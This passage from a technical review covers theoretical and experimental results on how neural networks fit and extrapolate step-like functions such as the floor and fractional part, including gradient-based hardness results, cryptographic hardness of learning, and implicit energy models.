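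Hong and colleagues then replaced each ReLU with a "Hat" unit, a tent-shaped function that three ReLUs can also compute. With suitably scaled tents, the ratio of the rates stays bounded as n grows. A ReLU network three times as wide can compute any function that a one-layer Hat network can, so the Hat network's advantage is in training. Changing one of its output weights changes the function only locally, while in a ReLU network it changes the function everywhere on one side of the breakpoint.

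Hong and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 8,000 units to fit sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). The ReLU and tanh networks learned the slower waves first, but the Hat network did not. The Hat network also started with larger random weights, with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0.1, so the type of unit was not the only difference. Hat networks are continuous, so they still need a ramp at every jump.

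Spectral bias slows a network's learning of sharp edges but does not prevent it. Even with this bias, a network can easily fit most of the variance in the fractional part.

### Gradients with little information about the target

The slowest harmonic of {1000x} completes a thousand cycles between 0 and 1, so the function has no slow waves to learn first. In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) study targets {ax} in which the multiplier a is an unknown whole number from 0 to A − 1. They ask how much the gradient changes when a changes but the network's weights stay the same. If the gradient hardly changes, gradient descent gets almost no information about which multiplier produced the data.

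Their measure is the variance of the gradient over a random choice of a, with x uniform between 0 and 1. They prove that this variance is at most

C·G·V²·(log A + 1)^(5/2)/√A.

Here C is a constant, G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights, and V is the total rise and fall of the wave over one period. The bound holds for any network with well-defined gradients. The argument has three steps:

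1. The derivative of the squared error with respect to a weight w is the average of 2(f(x) − y)·∂f/∂w. Only the term containing y depends on a, so a affects the gradient only through the correlation between the target and the fixed function ∂f/∂w.
2. Targets with different multipliers are nearly uncorrelated. For the sawtooth, the correlation between {ax} and {bx} is g²/(ab), where g is the greatest common divisor of a and b. It is 1/70 for the multipliers 7 and 10. Some pairs are more closely related, such as 10 and 20, with a correlation of 1/2, but they are rare.
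3. No function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions. If A targets were exactly uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with ∂f/∂w would add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/A. For nearly uncorrelated targets, Takhanov and colleagues use a generalisation called the Boas–Bellman inequality, which gives the weaker rate of about 1/√A.

The bound is useful only when A is very large. Even without the constant C, the logarithmic factor outweighs 1/√A until A reaches several hundred thousand. Takhanov and colleagues also show that an algorithm using approximate gradients can identify a only if it takes well over A^(1/6) steps, up to logarithmic factors. For A = 1,000,000, A^(1/6) is only 10, so this result alone does not rule out identifying a in a training run of ordinary length.

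They tested the prediction by training a ReLU network with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units on 1,000 examples of {ax}, with x between −100 and 100. For each A, they repeated the training with five random values of a. Each run made 100 passes through the data with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. For large A, the mean squared error never fell below 1/12, the error of always answering 1/2.

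This result fits the theorem, but the experiment had other limits that could also explain it:

- **Examples:** The interval contains 200a teeth, so there are 5/a examples per tooth. For a = 10, that is one example for every two teeth, too few to show their shape.
- **Pieces:** The first layer can produce at most 65 linear pieces, and each of the 128 units in the next layer can add one breakpoint to each piece. The maximum is 65 × 129 = 8,385 pieces. An approximation with two pieces per tooth would exceed this for any a above 20.
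- **Updates:** Each batch contained all 1,000 examples, so 100 epochs amounted to only 100 updates. With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam typically moves a parameter by no more than about 0.001 per update, or 0.1 in total.

Too few examples would explain poor predictions at new inputs, but not a failure to fit the training points. The network had 8,577 parameters, enough in principle to memorise 1,000 points, but 100 small updates were probably too few for it to do so. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether uninformative gradients or too little training caused the failure.

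A second experiment by Takhanov and colleagues measured the gradients directly. The target was the last binary digit of ax mod p, for primes p between 300 and 3,000. At 20 random settings of a network's weights, they computed how much the gradient varied across all multipliers a. Relative to the network's sensitivity, the variance fell roughly as 1/p, faster than the 1/√p they had proved. This is better evidence for the mechanism because it does not depend on the length of training, but it covers only random weights, not those a network reaches during training.

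Gradient descent can also fail on a problem that another method solves easily. If {ax} is 0 at x = 0.3 and 0.1 at x = 0.3001, the slope between the two points is 1,000, so the multiplier a is 1,000 unless the function wrapped around between them. A program that looks for close pairs of inputs can therefore recover the multiplier from a modest number of exact examples.

### The statistical query model

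Researchers often study the limits of gradient descent with the statistical query model. In this model, an algorithm queries the data by choosing a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receiving its average over the data, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. An algorithm counts as efficient if it needs few queries and does not need an extremely small τ.

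A gradient is an average over examples, so training with approximate gradients fits this model. With squared error, the gradient depends on the target only through averages of y multiplied by some function of x. Queries for such averages are called correlational. General statistical queries are more powerful because they can use y in other ways, such as measuring how often it lies between 0.2 and 0.3.

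The statistical query dimension of a family of functions is roughly the size of its largest set of nearly uncorrelated members. When the dimension is large, each query rules out only a few candidates. Takhanov and colleagues show that the dimension of their family grows at least as fast as A^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Comparing two nearby inputs avoids this limit because it uses individual examples.

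### Learning with rounding

In learning with rounding (LWR), a problem from cryptography, rounding protects a secret from every known efficient algorithm, including those that examine individual examples. The secret w is a list of n whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. Each example has an input x, which is another such list chosen at random, and a label computed in three steps. One multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products to get the inner product w·x, takes the remainder modulo q, and rescales and rounds it to one of p levels, where p is smaller than q:

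y = (1/p)·round((p/q)·(w·x mod q)).

For example, let q = 12, p = 3, w = (5, 7) and x = (4, 3). The inner product is 20 + 21 = 41, and its remainder modulo 12 is 5. Multiplying by 3/12 gives 1.25, which rounds to 1, so the label is 1/3. The remainders 2, 3, 4 and 5 all produce this label.

The task is to tell such examples apart from examples with random labels. Without rounding, the examples would be linear equations modulo q, which a computer could solve quickly by elimination when q is prime. Rounding makes each equation slightly uncertain, and elimination multiplies and adds these uncertainties until they hide the answer. The better-known learning with errors (LWE) problem adds small random errors to the equations instead of rounding them.

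Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, use LWR to show that some ReLU networks are hard to learn. The unknown network has d inputs, two hidden layers and a size of at most some fixed power of d. The learner receives exact examples of the network's output on inputs drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and it may output any function that predicts well, not necessarily a network. The researchers prove that if an algorithm can always reach a small error in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of d, then some algorithm can solve LWR in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time grows somewhat faster than any fixed power, for example as n^(log n).

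The proof turns LWR examples into examples of a ReLU network. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Write the LWR function as a network on whole-number inputs. Before taking the remainder, w·x is a whole number with a limited range. One hidden layer can draw a continuous zigzag that passes through the correct label at each possible value.
2. Divide the number line into q intervals that a Gaussian variable enters with equal probability. A staircase with narrow ramps converts each real input to the number of its interval.
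3. Build a detector that equals 1 on the ramps and 0 a short distance away from them. Use it to make the network output 0 whenever any input lies on a ramp.
4. Replace each whole number in an LWR input with a random Gaussian value from the matching interval. Compute the new label from the old one and the detector, which does not require knowing the secret.
5. Give these examples to the learning algorithm. If it succeeds, its predictions can be used to predict the LWR labels better than a constant guess. This is impossible for random labels, so the algorithm distinguishes the two cases.

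The third step works around the half-jump bound by making the output uninformative wherever the staircase may be wrong. An earlier construction by Daniely and Vardi needed an extra layer to do this. Chen and colleagues do not need that layer because an LWR label depends on the inputs only through one whole number with a limited range.

They also prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that any statistical query algorithm for learning these networks needs either more than polynomially many queries or an extremely small tolerance. The proof replaces LWR with parity functions, which give the remainder modulo 2 of the sum of a hidden subset of bits. The result covers general statistical queries, not just correlational ones.

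Both theorems show that no efficient algorithm of the relevant kind can learn every network in a given class. The hard cases are networks designed to contain a secret, so a network that a company trains on ordinary data may be much easier to learn.

### One hidden layer

Chen and colleagues left open whether networks with a single hidden layer are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) shows that they are if the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. In that case, it is hard even to predict the labels slightly better than a constant does.

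Their proof uses continuous learning with errors. The secret is a direction w in d-dimensional space, and the labels are

z = γ·(w·x) + noise, modulo 1.

The known hardness proof requires the frequency γ to be at least 2√d. An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, to within a factor polynomial in d. Researchers believe this is hard even for quantum computers.

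In the proof, Li and colleagues replace the remainder, which has jumps, with a continuous periodic zigzag. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute this zigzag exactly on any bounded interval, but the network is still hard to learn because the learner does not know the direction along which the zigzag varies.

The noise also matters because lattice reduction, a method that searches for short vectors, can solve some similar problems when the labels are exact or nearly exact. Li and colleagues leave open the case of exponentially small noise for one hidden layer, but they question the practical value of an algorithm that would work only in that case, since real data always contain some noise.

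### The assumption after the cryptographic results of 2026

Several results in 2026 weakened confidence in related cryptographic problems, but none of them solves the version of LWR that Chen and colleagues use. The related problems involve structured lattices, which have algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The LWR problem in the learning theorem uses generic lattices, which lack these properties.

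On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices. An internal version of its Claude model found the results, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. One paper describes a quantum attack that solves certain structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the structured forms of LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

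The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices. It also found no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems based on structured or unstructured lattices. Other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical basis of the unstructured systems.

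*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a different attack, which runs on ordinary computers. The method, written up by ChatGPT, relies on theorems from other preprints and extends to unstructured LWE. Its running time is only slightly below exponential. If N is the size of the encoded problem, the exponent is about N/√(log N), compared with (log N)² for a typical quasi-polynomial algorithm. For N = 1,000,000, these are about 269,000 and 191, ignoring constant factors. The method is therefore far too slow to contradict the assumption of Chen and colleagues, which rules out only quasi-polynomial algorithms.

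Other reports from 2026 also leave the assumption in place:

- In August, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have threatened the basis of the result on one hidden layer. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry soon proved that the algorithm cannot work, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports.
- Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, broke a commitment scheme based on a structured form of LWR. The fault was in the scheme's design, and the attack did not solve LWR itself.
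- In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed weaknesses in other cryptography now in use. The companies said that these are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards.

The evidence for the LWR assumption was indirect even before 2026. LWR is provably as hard as LWE when q is large compared with the number of examples. But the learning theorem requires q to be polynomial in n and allows any polynomial number of examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no proof from standard LWE covers this case, so new evidence that LWE is hard does not automatically apply to LWR here. Their statistical query theorem does not depend on any of these assumptions.

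### Rounding a single number

Rounding one number is not hard in the sense of these theorems. If n = 1, an LWR secret is a single number from 0 to q − 1, and a program can test every candidate against a few examples. If n = 100 and q = 1,000, there are 10^300 candidates. Takhanov and colleagues cite an earlier statistical query bound for functions of a hidden inner product modulo p. It also grows exponentially with n, as p^((n−1)/2), which is 1 when n = 1.

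If the direction w is known, the learner can compute t = w·x and only needs to learn how the label depends on this one number. This can still require many examples when the frequency is high, because the range of t may cover many teeth.

The ordinary floor function has neither a hidden direction nor an unknown frequency. A program can sort the examples by input, join neighbouring points with straight lines and convert the result into a one-layer ReLU network. This takes little longer than sorting, and the error on the training range falls in proportion to 1/N. Gradient descent may need much longer to find an equally good network, but none of these hardness theorems shows that it must fail.

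## What is proved about behaviour past the training range

A network that fits the floor function closely from 0 to 10 also gives an output at 100, where it had no training examples. The architecture determines the general form of that output. For a ReLU network with one input, the graph is a straight line far enough outside the training range. Theorems about training show how soon the line begins and, in simple cases, which line it is.

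### Straight tails and flat tails

A ReLU network with one input has finitely many breakpoints, so its slope is constant beyond the outermost breakpoint on each side. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that with several inputs, the slope also becomes constant far enough along any ray from the origin, whatever the network's depth and width. A unit in the first layer computes ReLU(w·x + b). At distance z along a ray with direction u, the input to the ReLU is z(w·u) + b, and its sign stops changing once z is large enough. The unit then stays on or stays off, so its output is linear in z. The second layer therefore receives inputs that are linear in z, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the output.

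Ziyin and colleagues prove a matching result for networks of tanh units, whose S-shaped response levels off at −1 and 1. Far out along a ray, the output of each first-layer unit approaches a fixed value, so the outputs of later layers do too, and the network approaches a constant. Neither tanh nor ReLU networks can continue a periodic function such as a sine wave, because a straight line does not oscillate. The argument depends only on how a unit responds to very large inputs, so it also applies to smooth relatives of ReLU such as Swish.

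On a rounding-type function, a straight tail has bounded error only if it has the right slope, which is 0 for the fractional part and 1 for the floor function. The best such tails are the constant 1/2 and the line x − 1/2, respectively. A ReLU network could therefore stay within 1/2 of the floor function indefinitely, although it would miss every jump beyond its last breakpoint. A tanh network's error would grow without limit, because its output is bounded and the floor function is not.

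Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, also show that the output of a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches its final constant exponentially as the input moves away from the training range. The rate depends on the weights and can be slow. A single unit tanh(x/100) reaches only 0.76 at x = 100, and from there its distance to 1 halves each time x increases by about 35.

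The final constant can be far from the last value in the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the target is 9 at both ends. The network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

The output of a network of 64 GELU units trained on the same data grew in both directions past the training range. Each GELU is flat on one side and rises on the other, but 34 of the units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so some units kept growing in each direction. The output's slope was 5.50 in the right tail and −5.93 in the left. The output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where x² is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of various widths, 14 grew without limit on both sides.

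### How soon the line begins

The counting argument does not determine where the last breakpoint lies, which could be at 10 or at a million. Xu and colleagues prove that for one class of trained networks, the output becomes nearly linear soon after the input leaves the training range.

The theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime, the network is infinitely wide, starts with random weights of a particular scale, and follows gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method with an explicit solution. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of kernel values K(x, xᵢ), which measure how similar x is to each training input xᵢ.

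According to the theorem, as an input tv moves out along a direction v, the network's slope in that direction approaches a constant. The slope is within ε of this constant once t is of order 1/ε, so halving the deviation takes about twice the distance.

The number of units that have yet to switch on or off determines the rate. Training in this regime barely moves the breakpoints from their random starting positions. With one input and Gaussian weights and biases of equal scale, the share of units whose breakpoint lies further than t from zero is (2/π)·arctan(1/t), or about 6% at t = 10 and 0.6% at t = 100. Only these units can still change the slope.

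Real networks have finite width and are trained in finite steps, so Xu and colleagues also tested whether such networks extrapolate linearly. They trained networks with two or four layers on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions, in over 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each network, they recorded the output along 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the training range to ten times its size further out, and fitted a straight line to the outputs in each direction. The line accounted for over 99% of the variation in more than 96% of cases, so the result holds for networks far from the idealised regime. However, none of the target functions had jumps, and such a good overall fit still leaves room for a bend close to the training range.

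Extrapolating in a straight line is not a problem if the target is itself a straight line. Xu and colleagues prove that a network in the same regime learns a linear target correctly everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. With one input, this means examples on both sides of zero. In their experiments, networks often extrapolated a linear target badly when some inputs were restricted to positive values during training.

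Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread, removes the unlimited growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) studies infinitely wide networks that begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. In these networks, the kernel value K(x, x) is the same constant for every input, and no other kernel value can exceed it in size, so a weighted sum of kernel values stays bounded however far x moves. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their claim of unbounded growth to networks without normalisation that output an unrestricted number, and they note that some networks with many inputs drift towards a constant instead. The floor function is itself unbounded, so a network with bounded output still approximates it with an error that grows without limit as x moves further out.

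### The floor function at x = 100

Hanin's theorem gives the exact line for networks with one input. Among all such networks that fit the examples perfectly, those with the smallest weight penalty extend the straight line through the last two examples forever. On the other side, they extend the line through the first two examples. The following calculation is derived from this theorem, not from an experiment.

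For example, a network might be trained on 100 examples of the floor function, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 9.9. The last two examples, at 9.8 and 9.9, both have the target 9. The line through them is flat, so the network outputs 9 for every larger input. At x = 100, the floor function is 100, so the network is wrong by 91.

The line x − 1/2 fits the examples much less well than the network does, with a mean squared error of 0.085 compared with zero. The network is also better at new inputs between 0 and 10, where its mean squared error is 0.03 and the line's is 0.083. The network's error there comes from replacing each of the nine jumps with a ramp 0.1 wide that ends at the jump. But the line is never wrong by more than 1/2 at any input, including 100.

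The same happens with the fractional part. The last two training examples have target values 0.8 and 0.9, so the final slope is 1 and the network continues along the line x − 9. At x = 100, it outputs 91, but the correct value is 0. Always predicting 1/2 would again give an error of at most 1/2.

| Target | Model | Mean squared error on the examples | Mean squared error from 0 to 10 | Output at 100 | Error at 100 |
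|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor(x) | smallest-penalty network | 0 | 0.03 | 9 | 91 |
| floor(x) | x − 1/2 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| {x} | smallest-penalty network | 0 | 0.03 | 91 | 91 |
| {x} | 1/2 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A better fit inside the training range can therefore come with a much worse fit outside it. More data can also make the fit outside worse. With only one example in the middle of each plateau, the smallest-penalty network is the line x − 1/2, and its error at x = 100 is 0.5. With the 100 examples above, the error there is 91.

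The result also depends heavily on where the data stop. If we add one more example at x = 10.0, where the floor function is 10, the line through the last two examples has slope 10, and the network continues it forever. Its output at x = 100 changes from 9 to 910. For the fractional part, the extra example changes the final slope from 1 to −9, and the output at x = 100 becomes −810.

An actual trained network can depart from this idealisation in several ways:

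- Training may stop before the fit is exact. Because of spectral bias, a network early in training may resemble the line x − 1/2 more than the staircase, and its tail may then be closer to the truth.
- The last plateau may be slightly tilted. A slope of 0.1 instead of 0 raises the output at 100 from 9 to about 18.
- A unit that outputs zero on all the training inputs keeps its random initial weights if there is no weight decay. If its breakpoint lies beyond 9.9, it bends the tail at a point that has nothing to do with the data.
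- A different training regime may favour a different line. In the infinitely wide networks of Xu and colleagues, the final slope depends on all the training data and not only on the last two examples.

Hanin's theorem does not cover deeper networks or other types of unit. Depth and unit type affect the slope of the tail and where it begins, but no ReLU network can have steps beyond its last breakpoint.

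### Many continuations of the same data

The obstacle so far has been the network's architecture. But even a learner that could represent any function couldn't determine from the training data alone how the target continues past the training range. For this reason, Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation "an ill-posed problem in general".

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, make the point precise. They call two functions P₁ and P₂ observationally equivalent on a training range, to within ε, if their root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most ε. Suppose one of the two produced n examples, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each target. Any procedure that uses only these examples to decide which function it was has a worst-case probability of being right of at most

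Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It equals 1/2 at zero and rises towards 1.

The worst-case probability of being right cannot exceed the average over the two functions. For given inputs, P₁ and P₂ each give a list of n targets, and the observed targets are one of these lists plus noise, which is equally large in both cases. The best possible procedure picks the list closer to the observed targets, and its chance of being right depends only on the distance between the lists divided by the noise level. Averaging over random inputs then gives the bound.

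With ε = 0.071 and σ = 0.5, the bound is 62% for 20 examples and 84% for 200. For 10,000 examples it is practically 100% and no longer rules anything out. The proposition is therefore informative only when noise hides the difference between the candidates. The bound also applies to comparing training errors and to testing on held-out examples from the same range.

Step functions are the extreme case. The floor function and a copy that stays at 9 from x = 10 onwards are identical for inputs from 0 up to but not including 10, so ε = 0 and the bound is exactly 1/2 for any number of examples.

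Aguilar and colleagues illustrate the problem with sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial. The two differ by at most about 1% between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. The researchers trained tanh networks with five hidden layers on noise-free examples of each function. Inside the training range, the average error was below 1% of the target's average size. Between π and 3π, the networks continued in almost the same way whichever function they were trained on. Measured against the sine, the error was 155.9% for a network trained on the sine and 154.3% for one trained on the polynomial.

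TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google researchers pretrained on many time series, continued both sets of data roughly as a sine wave. Its error relative to the sine was 8.9% on the sine data and 9.5% on the polynomial data, so it forecast the sine well and the polynomial very badly. The tendency to continue data as a wave was already in the model. A user can build the same tendency into a network by giving it sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs, which reduced the network's error on the sine to 0.3%.

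These examples contained no noise, so the proposition does not limit what a perfect procedure could learn from them. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge this, but show that an ordinary selection method still sometimes chooses the wrong model. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, to choose among four ways of modelling a sine wave. It chose the periodic model in 81.3% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the others.

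One remedy is to test the candidate models on data from a narrow strip just outside the training range, where their predictions begin to diverge. This test selected the periodic model in every trial. If two candidates move apart at a rate r beyond the boundary, their root-mean-square difference over a strip of width √3·ε/r is at least ε.

The strip distinguishes the floor function from its flat alternative immediately, because the two differ by 1 as soon as x reaches 10. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, four examples between 10 and 11 identify the right candidate with a probability of about 98%. But they don't rule out other functions, such as one that follows the floor up to 11 and then stays at 10, which fits the data in the strip as well as the floor does. Each new strip moves the boundary of the training range outwards, and the same question arises there.

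An assumption about which functions are simple can determine a continuation without further data. Dakhmouche and Gorji prefer functions that satisfy a differential equation with a short description. This preference gives the wrong continuation for step functions. The floor function satisfies y′ = 0 on every plateau, and the smooth solutions of this equation are constants, so the simplest continuation stays at the value of the last plateau. The fractional part satisfies y′ = 1 between its jumps, so its simplest continuation is a rising line. Minimising the weight penalty gives the same continuations.

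### A single step and an endless staircase

Rocha and colleagues give two conditions for correct extrapolation. The network must be able to express the target (representability), and the training data must determine which of the functions it can express is the right one (observability). For a ReLU network, they take observability to mean that every breakpoint of the target lies inside the training range, so that the data include part of each outermost piece.

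A single step that is 0 below x = 3 and 1 from 3 onwards strictly fails the first condition because it jumps. But its two levels are straight lines, which the network can express exactly. If the training range includes part of both levels, the smallest-penalty network continues 0 to the left and 1 to the right indefinitely. It makes errors only between the last example before the jump and the first one after it.

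This requires at least two examples on each level. Suppose the last two examples have targets 0 at x = 2.9 and 1 at x = 3.0. Both lie on the ramp, so the network continues the ramp's slope of 10 and outputs 971 at x = 100. A few more examples on the upper level prevent this.

The same reasoning applies to any staircase with a finite number of steps if the data extend past the last jump at each end. The rule to brake when the distance ahead falls below 20 metres is an example. Training distances from 5 to 50 metres include both outcomes, so a network could continue the rule correctly to 200 metres. If the training distances ran only from 25 to 50 metres, the examples would not show the threshold.

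An endless staircase fails both conditions, and neither a larger network nor more data fixes this. A larger network has more pieces, but the data do not determine where to put them beyond the training range. If the training range is widened, it covers more jumps, but the network still continues in a straight line after the last one. In the example above, the network that stays at 9 is wrong by 1 from x = 10, by 2 from x = 11, and by one more at each later jump.

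With several inputs, a network can extrapolate poorly even when the training data covers every breakpoint. A linear target has no breakpoints, yet Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate it poorly when the training inputs cover only some directions. The breakpoint check doesn't account for this failure, but the broader form of observability does, because it requires the data to single out the right function. Neither condition guarantees that gradient descent will find the right network when one exists.

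### Guarantees for very smooth targets

For some families of functions, the values on a bounded range determine the values elsewhere. One such family is the holomorphic functions, which extend to complex numbers and have a derivative there. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are all holomorphic. If two holomorphic functions agree on any interval, however short, they agree on the whole connected region where both are defined. But they can be almost equal on a training range and far apart outside it, as the sine and its polynomial approximation are, so a useful guarantee must also limit how much small errors grow.

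Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove guarantees of this kind. In the case of one input, which they draw from earlier work, the training range runs from −1 to 1. The target must be holomorphic inside an oval in the complex plane called a Bernstein ellipse, which surrounds the training range and has a size parameter ρ > 1. It meets the real number line at ±(ρ + 1/ρ)/2. Extrapolation to the interval from −ω to ω is possible if

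ω + √(ω² − 1) < ρ,

which means that the interval lies inside the ellipse. If ρ = 4, for example, the ellipse reaches 2.125.

If ζ denotes the left-hand side, the best polynomial of degree n has an error that shrinks roughly as n(ζ/ρ)ⁿ. For ω = 1.25, ζ is 2, so with ρ = 4 each additional degree roughly halves the error. But errors inside the training range can grow by a factor of up to about n·ζⁿ outside it, which is 10,240 for n = 10. Limiting this growth requires a lower degree, and the error then falls much more slowly.

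The main theorems of Adcock and colleagues concern functions of many or even infinitely many inputs, where later inputs matter less and less. When such a function is learned from m random examples, the largest error over a box bigger than the training range falls as a power of m, up to logarithmic factors and a noise term. The bound holds for any distribution of test inputs within the box, and the box can extend further for inputs on which the function depends more smoothly. The theorems cover learning with both polynomials and tanh networks, but the networks are specially built to imitate polynomials. Adcock and colleagues note that these networks perform no better than the polynomials and differ from those in common use.

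A function with a jump lies outside this theory because a holomorphic function is continuous. If the jump is inside the training range, every Bernstein ellipse around that range contains it, so the theory allows no ρ above 1. If all the jumps are outside the range, the theory gives a definite but wrong answer. For example, rounding down gives 9 everywhere from x = 9 to 9.9, and the only holomorphic function that does the same is the constant 9, which is wrong once x reaches 10.

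Smoothing the jump does not help much. The function tanh(x/δ) is a smooth step of height 2 at zero. It is holomorphic near the real line, but it becomes infinite at complex points as close as πδ/2 to the line, and the ellipse must exclude them. For δ = 0.02, this limits ρ to about 1.03, so the guarantee reaches only to 1.0005, which is 0.05% beyond the edge of the training range. A ReLU network trained on both levels of the same step can nevertheless continue them almost exactly at any distance.

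## Experiments with small networks on functions with jumps

Theorems about ramps and straight tails describe idealised networks, so experiments are needed to show what ordinary training produces. When a network is trained on a step function, its largest errors can lie between the training points, and testing it only at those points misses them.

### Errors between the training points

Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025), in *SUPN*, trained several kinds of model on a function with five jumps. From −1 to 1, the function takes the values 1, 0, 4, 2, 4 and 2 in turn. Its largest jump, from 0 to 4, is at x = −0.375. The models included ordinary deep networks of tanh units and the researchers' own shallow universal polynomial networks (SUPNs), in which each tanh unit receives a trainable polynomial of the input. The training set held exact values at 2,000 points. The researchers used a grid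 of 3,001 points to choose which stage of training to keep and a grid of 17,001 points to measure the final error.

The SUPNs reached the lowest average error with the fewest parameters, but every method failed on maximum error. The networks could look correct at the training points yet have narrow spikes at the jumps, which were visible on the finest grid. The SUPNs had the worst spikes. For a continuous target, results on the two grids barely differed.

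The training loss measures error only at the training points, so it doesn't penalise a spike in the error between them. Near x = −0.375, these points are about 0.0015 apart, and about twelve points of the finest grid fall in each gap. One tanh network fitted the training points on both sides of the jump perfectly but rose from 0 to 4 at the wrong place in the gap. Its maximum error was therefore 4, the full height of the jump, while the half-jump bound permits an error as small as 2.

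This fault has little effect on the average error. Even if a network misplaced the jump by the full width of the gap, its root-mean-square error would be only about 4% of the target's root-mean-square size. The smallest-penalty ReLU network in Hanin's theorem would cross the gap in a straight line, without a spike, but Morrow and colleagues trained on squared error alone, with no penalty on large weights.

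### A continuous score with a discontinuous answer

The output of a model built from a continuous network can jump if the model chooses between candidate outputs. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of using a network for regression. An explicit model computes the output y directly from the input x. An implicit model computes a score E(x, y), called the energy, for each candidate y and returns the candidate with the lowest energy.

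Suppose the target is 0 below x = 3 and 1 from 3 onwards. One suitable energy is the distance from the point (x, y) to the nearest point on the target's graph:

| x | Energy of y = 0 | Energy of y = 0.5 | Energy of y = 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Each energy changes gradually with x, but the answer switches from 0 to 1 when the energy of 1 falls below the energy of 0. The energy's slope never exceeds 1, whereas a ramp of width δ has slope 1/δ. The half-jump bound does not apply, because choosing the candidate with the lowest energy is a discontinuous operation.

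Florence and colleagues prove that this construction works for any function whose graph is closed. A closed graph includes its boundary points, so at a jump it must contain the values on both sides. They also prove that if a network computes twice the distance to the graph with an error below ε, every pair (x, y) that the model returns lies within ε of the graph. With ε = 0.02, the model in the example might return 1 at x = 2.99, but it cannot return 0.5 anywhere.

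An implicit model can therefore misplace a jump, and its error between the predicted and true positions is the full height of the jump. This can give a larger squared error than a ramp. Suppose the jump has height 1 and is equally likely to be anywhere in a gap of length L between two training points. A straight ramp across the gap has an average integrated squared error of L/6, while a sharp jump in the middle has an average of L/4. But with the sharp jump, every output belongs to one level or the other, which matters when a value halfway between two valid actions is useless.

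The theorems show only that suitable energies exist. To learn one from data, Florence and colleagues use the following procedure in its simplest form:

1. For each training pair (x, y), draw wrong candidates ỹ at random from the permitted range of outputs. They typically use 256.
2. Adjust the network's weights to reduce −log[e^(−E(x, y)) / (e^(−E(x, y)) + Σ e^(−E(x, ỹ)))], where the sum runs over the wrong candidates. This lowers the energy of the correct output relative to the others.
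3. To answer for a new x, draw many candidates, typically 16,384, and compute their energies. Redraw candidates with a preference for low energy, add small random changes, and repeat with smaller changes. After three rounds, return the best candidate.

Even when the energy is accurate, the search may miss its lowest point. The search also takes time. On one real robot task, an implicit model took 7.2 milliseconds to compute an action, and an explicit model took 3.5.

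### Implicit models and ordinary regression compared

Florence and colleagues first fitted functions of one input between 0 and 1, using almost identical ReLU networks for the explicit and implicit models. One target had a single jump between two constants, and another had several sloping pieces separated by jumps. The explicit models passed through every intermediate value between the training points on either side of a jump. The implicit models switched sharply and still followed the slopes of the pieces. When the targets were random noise, the implicit models behaved much like a rule that copies the nearest training example.

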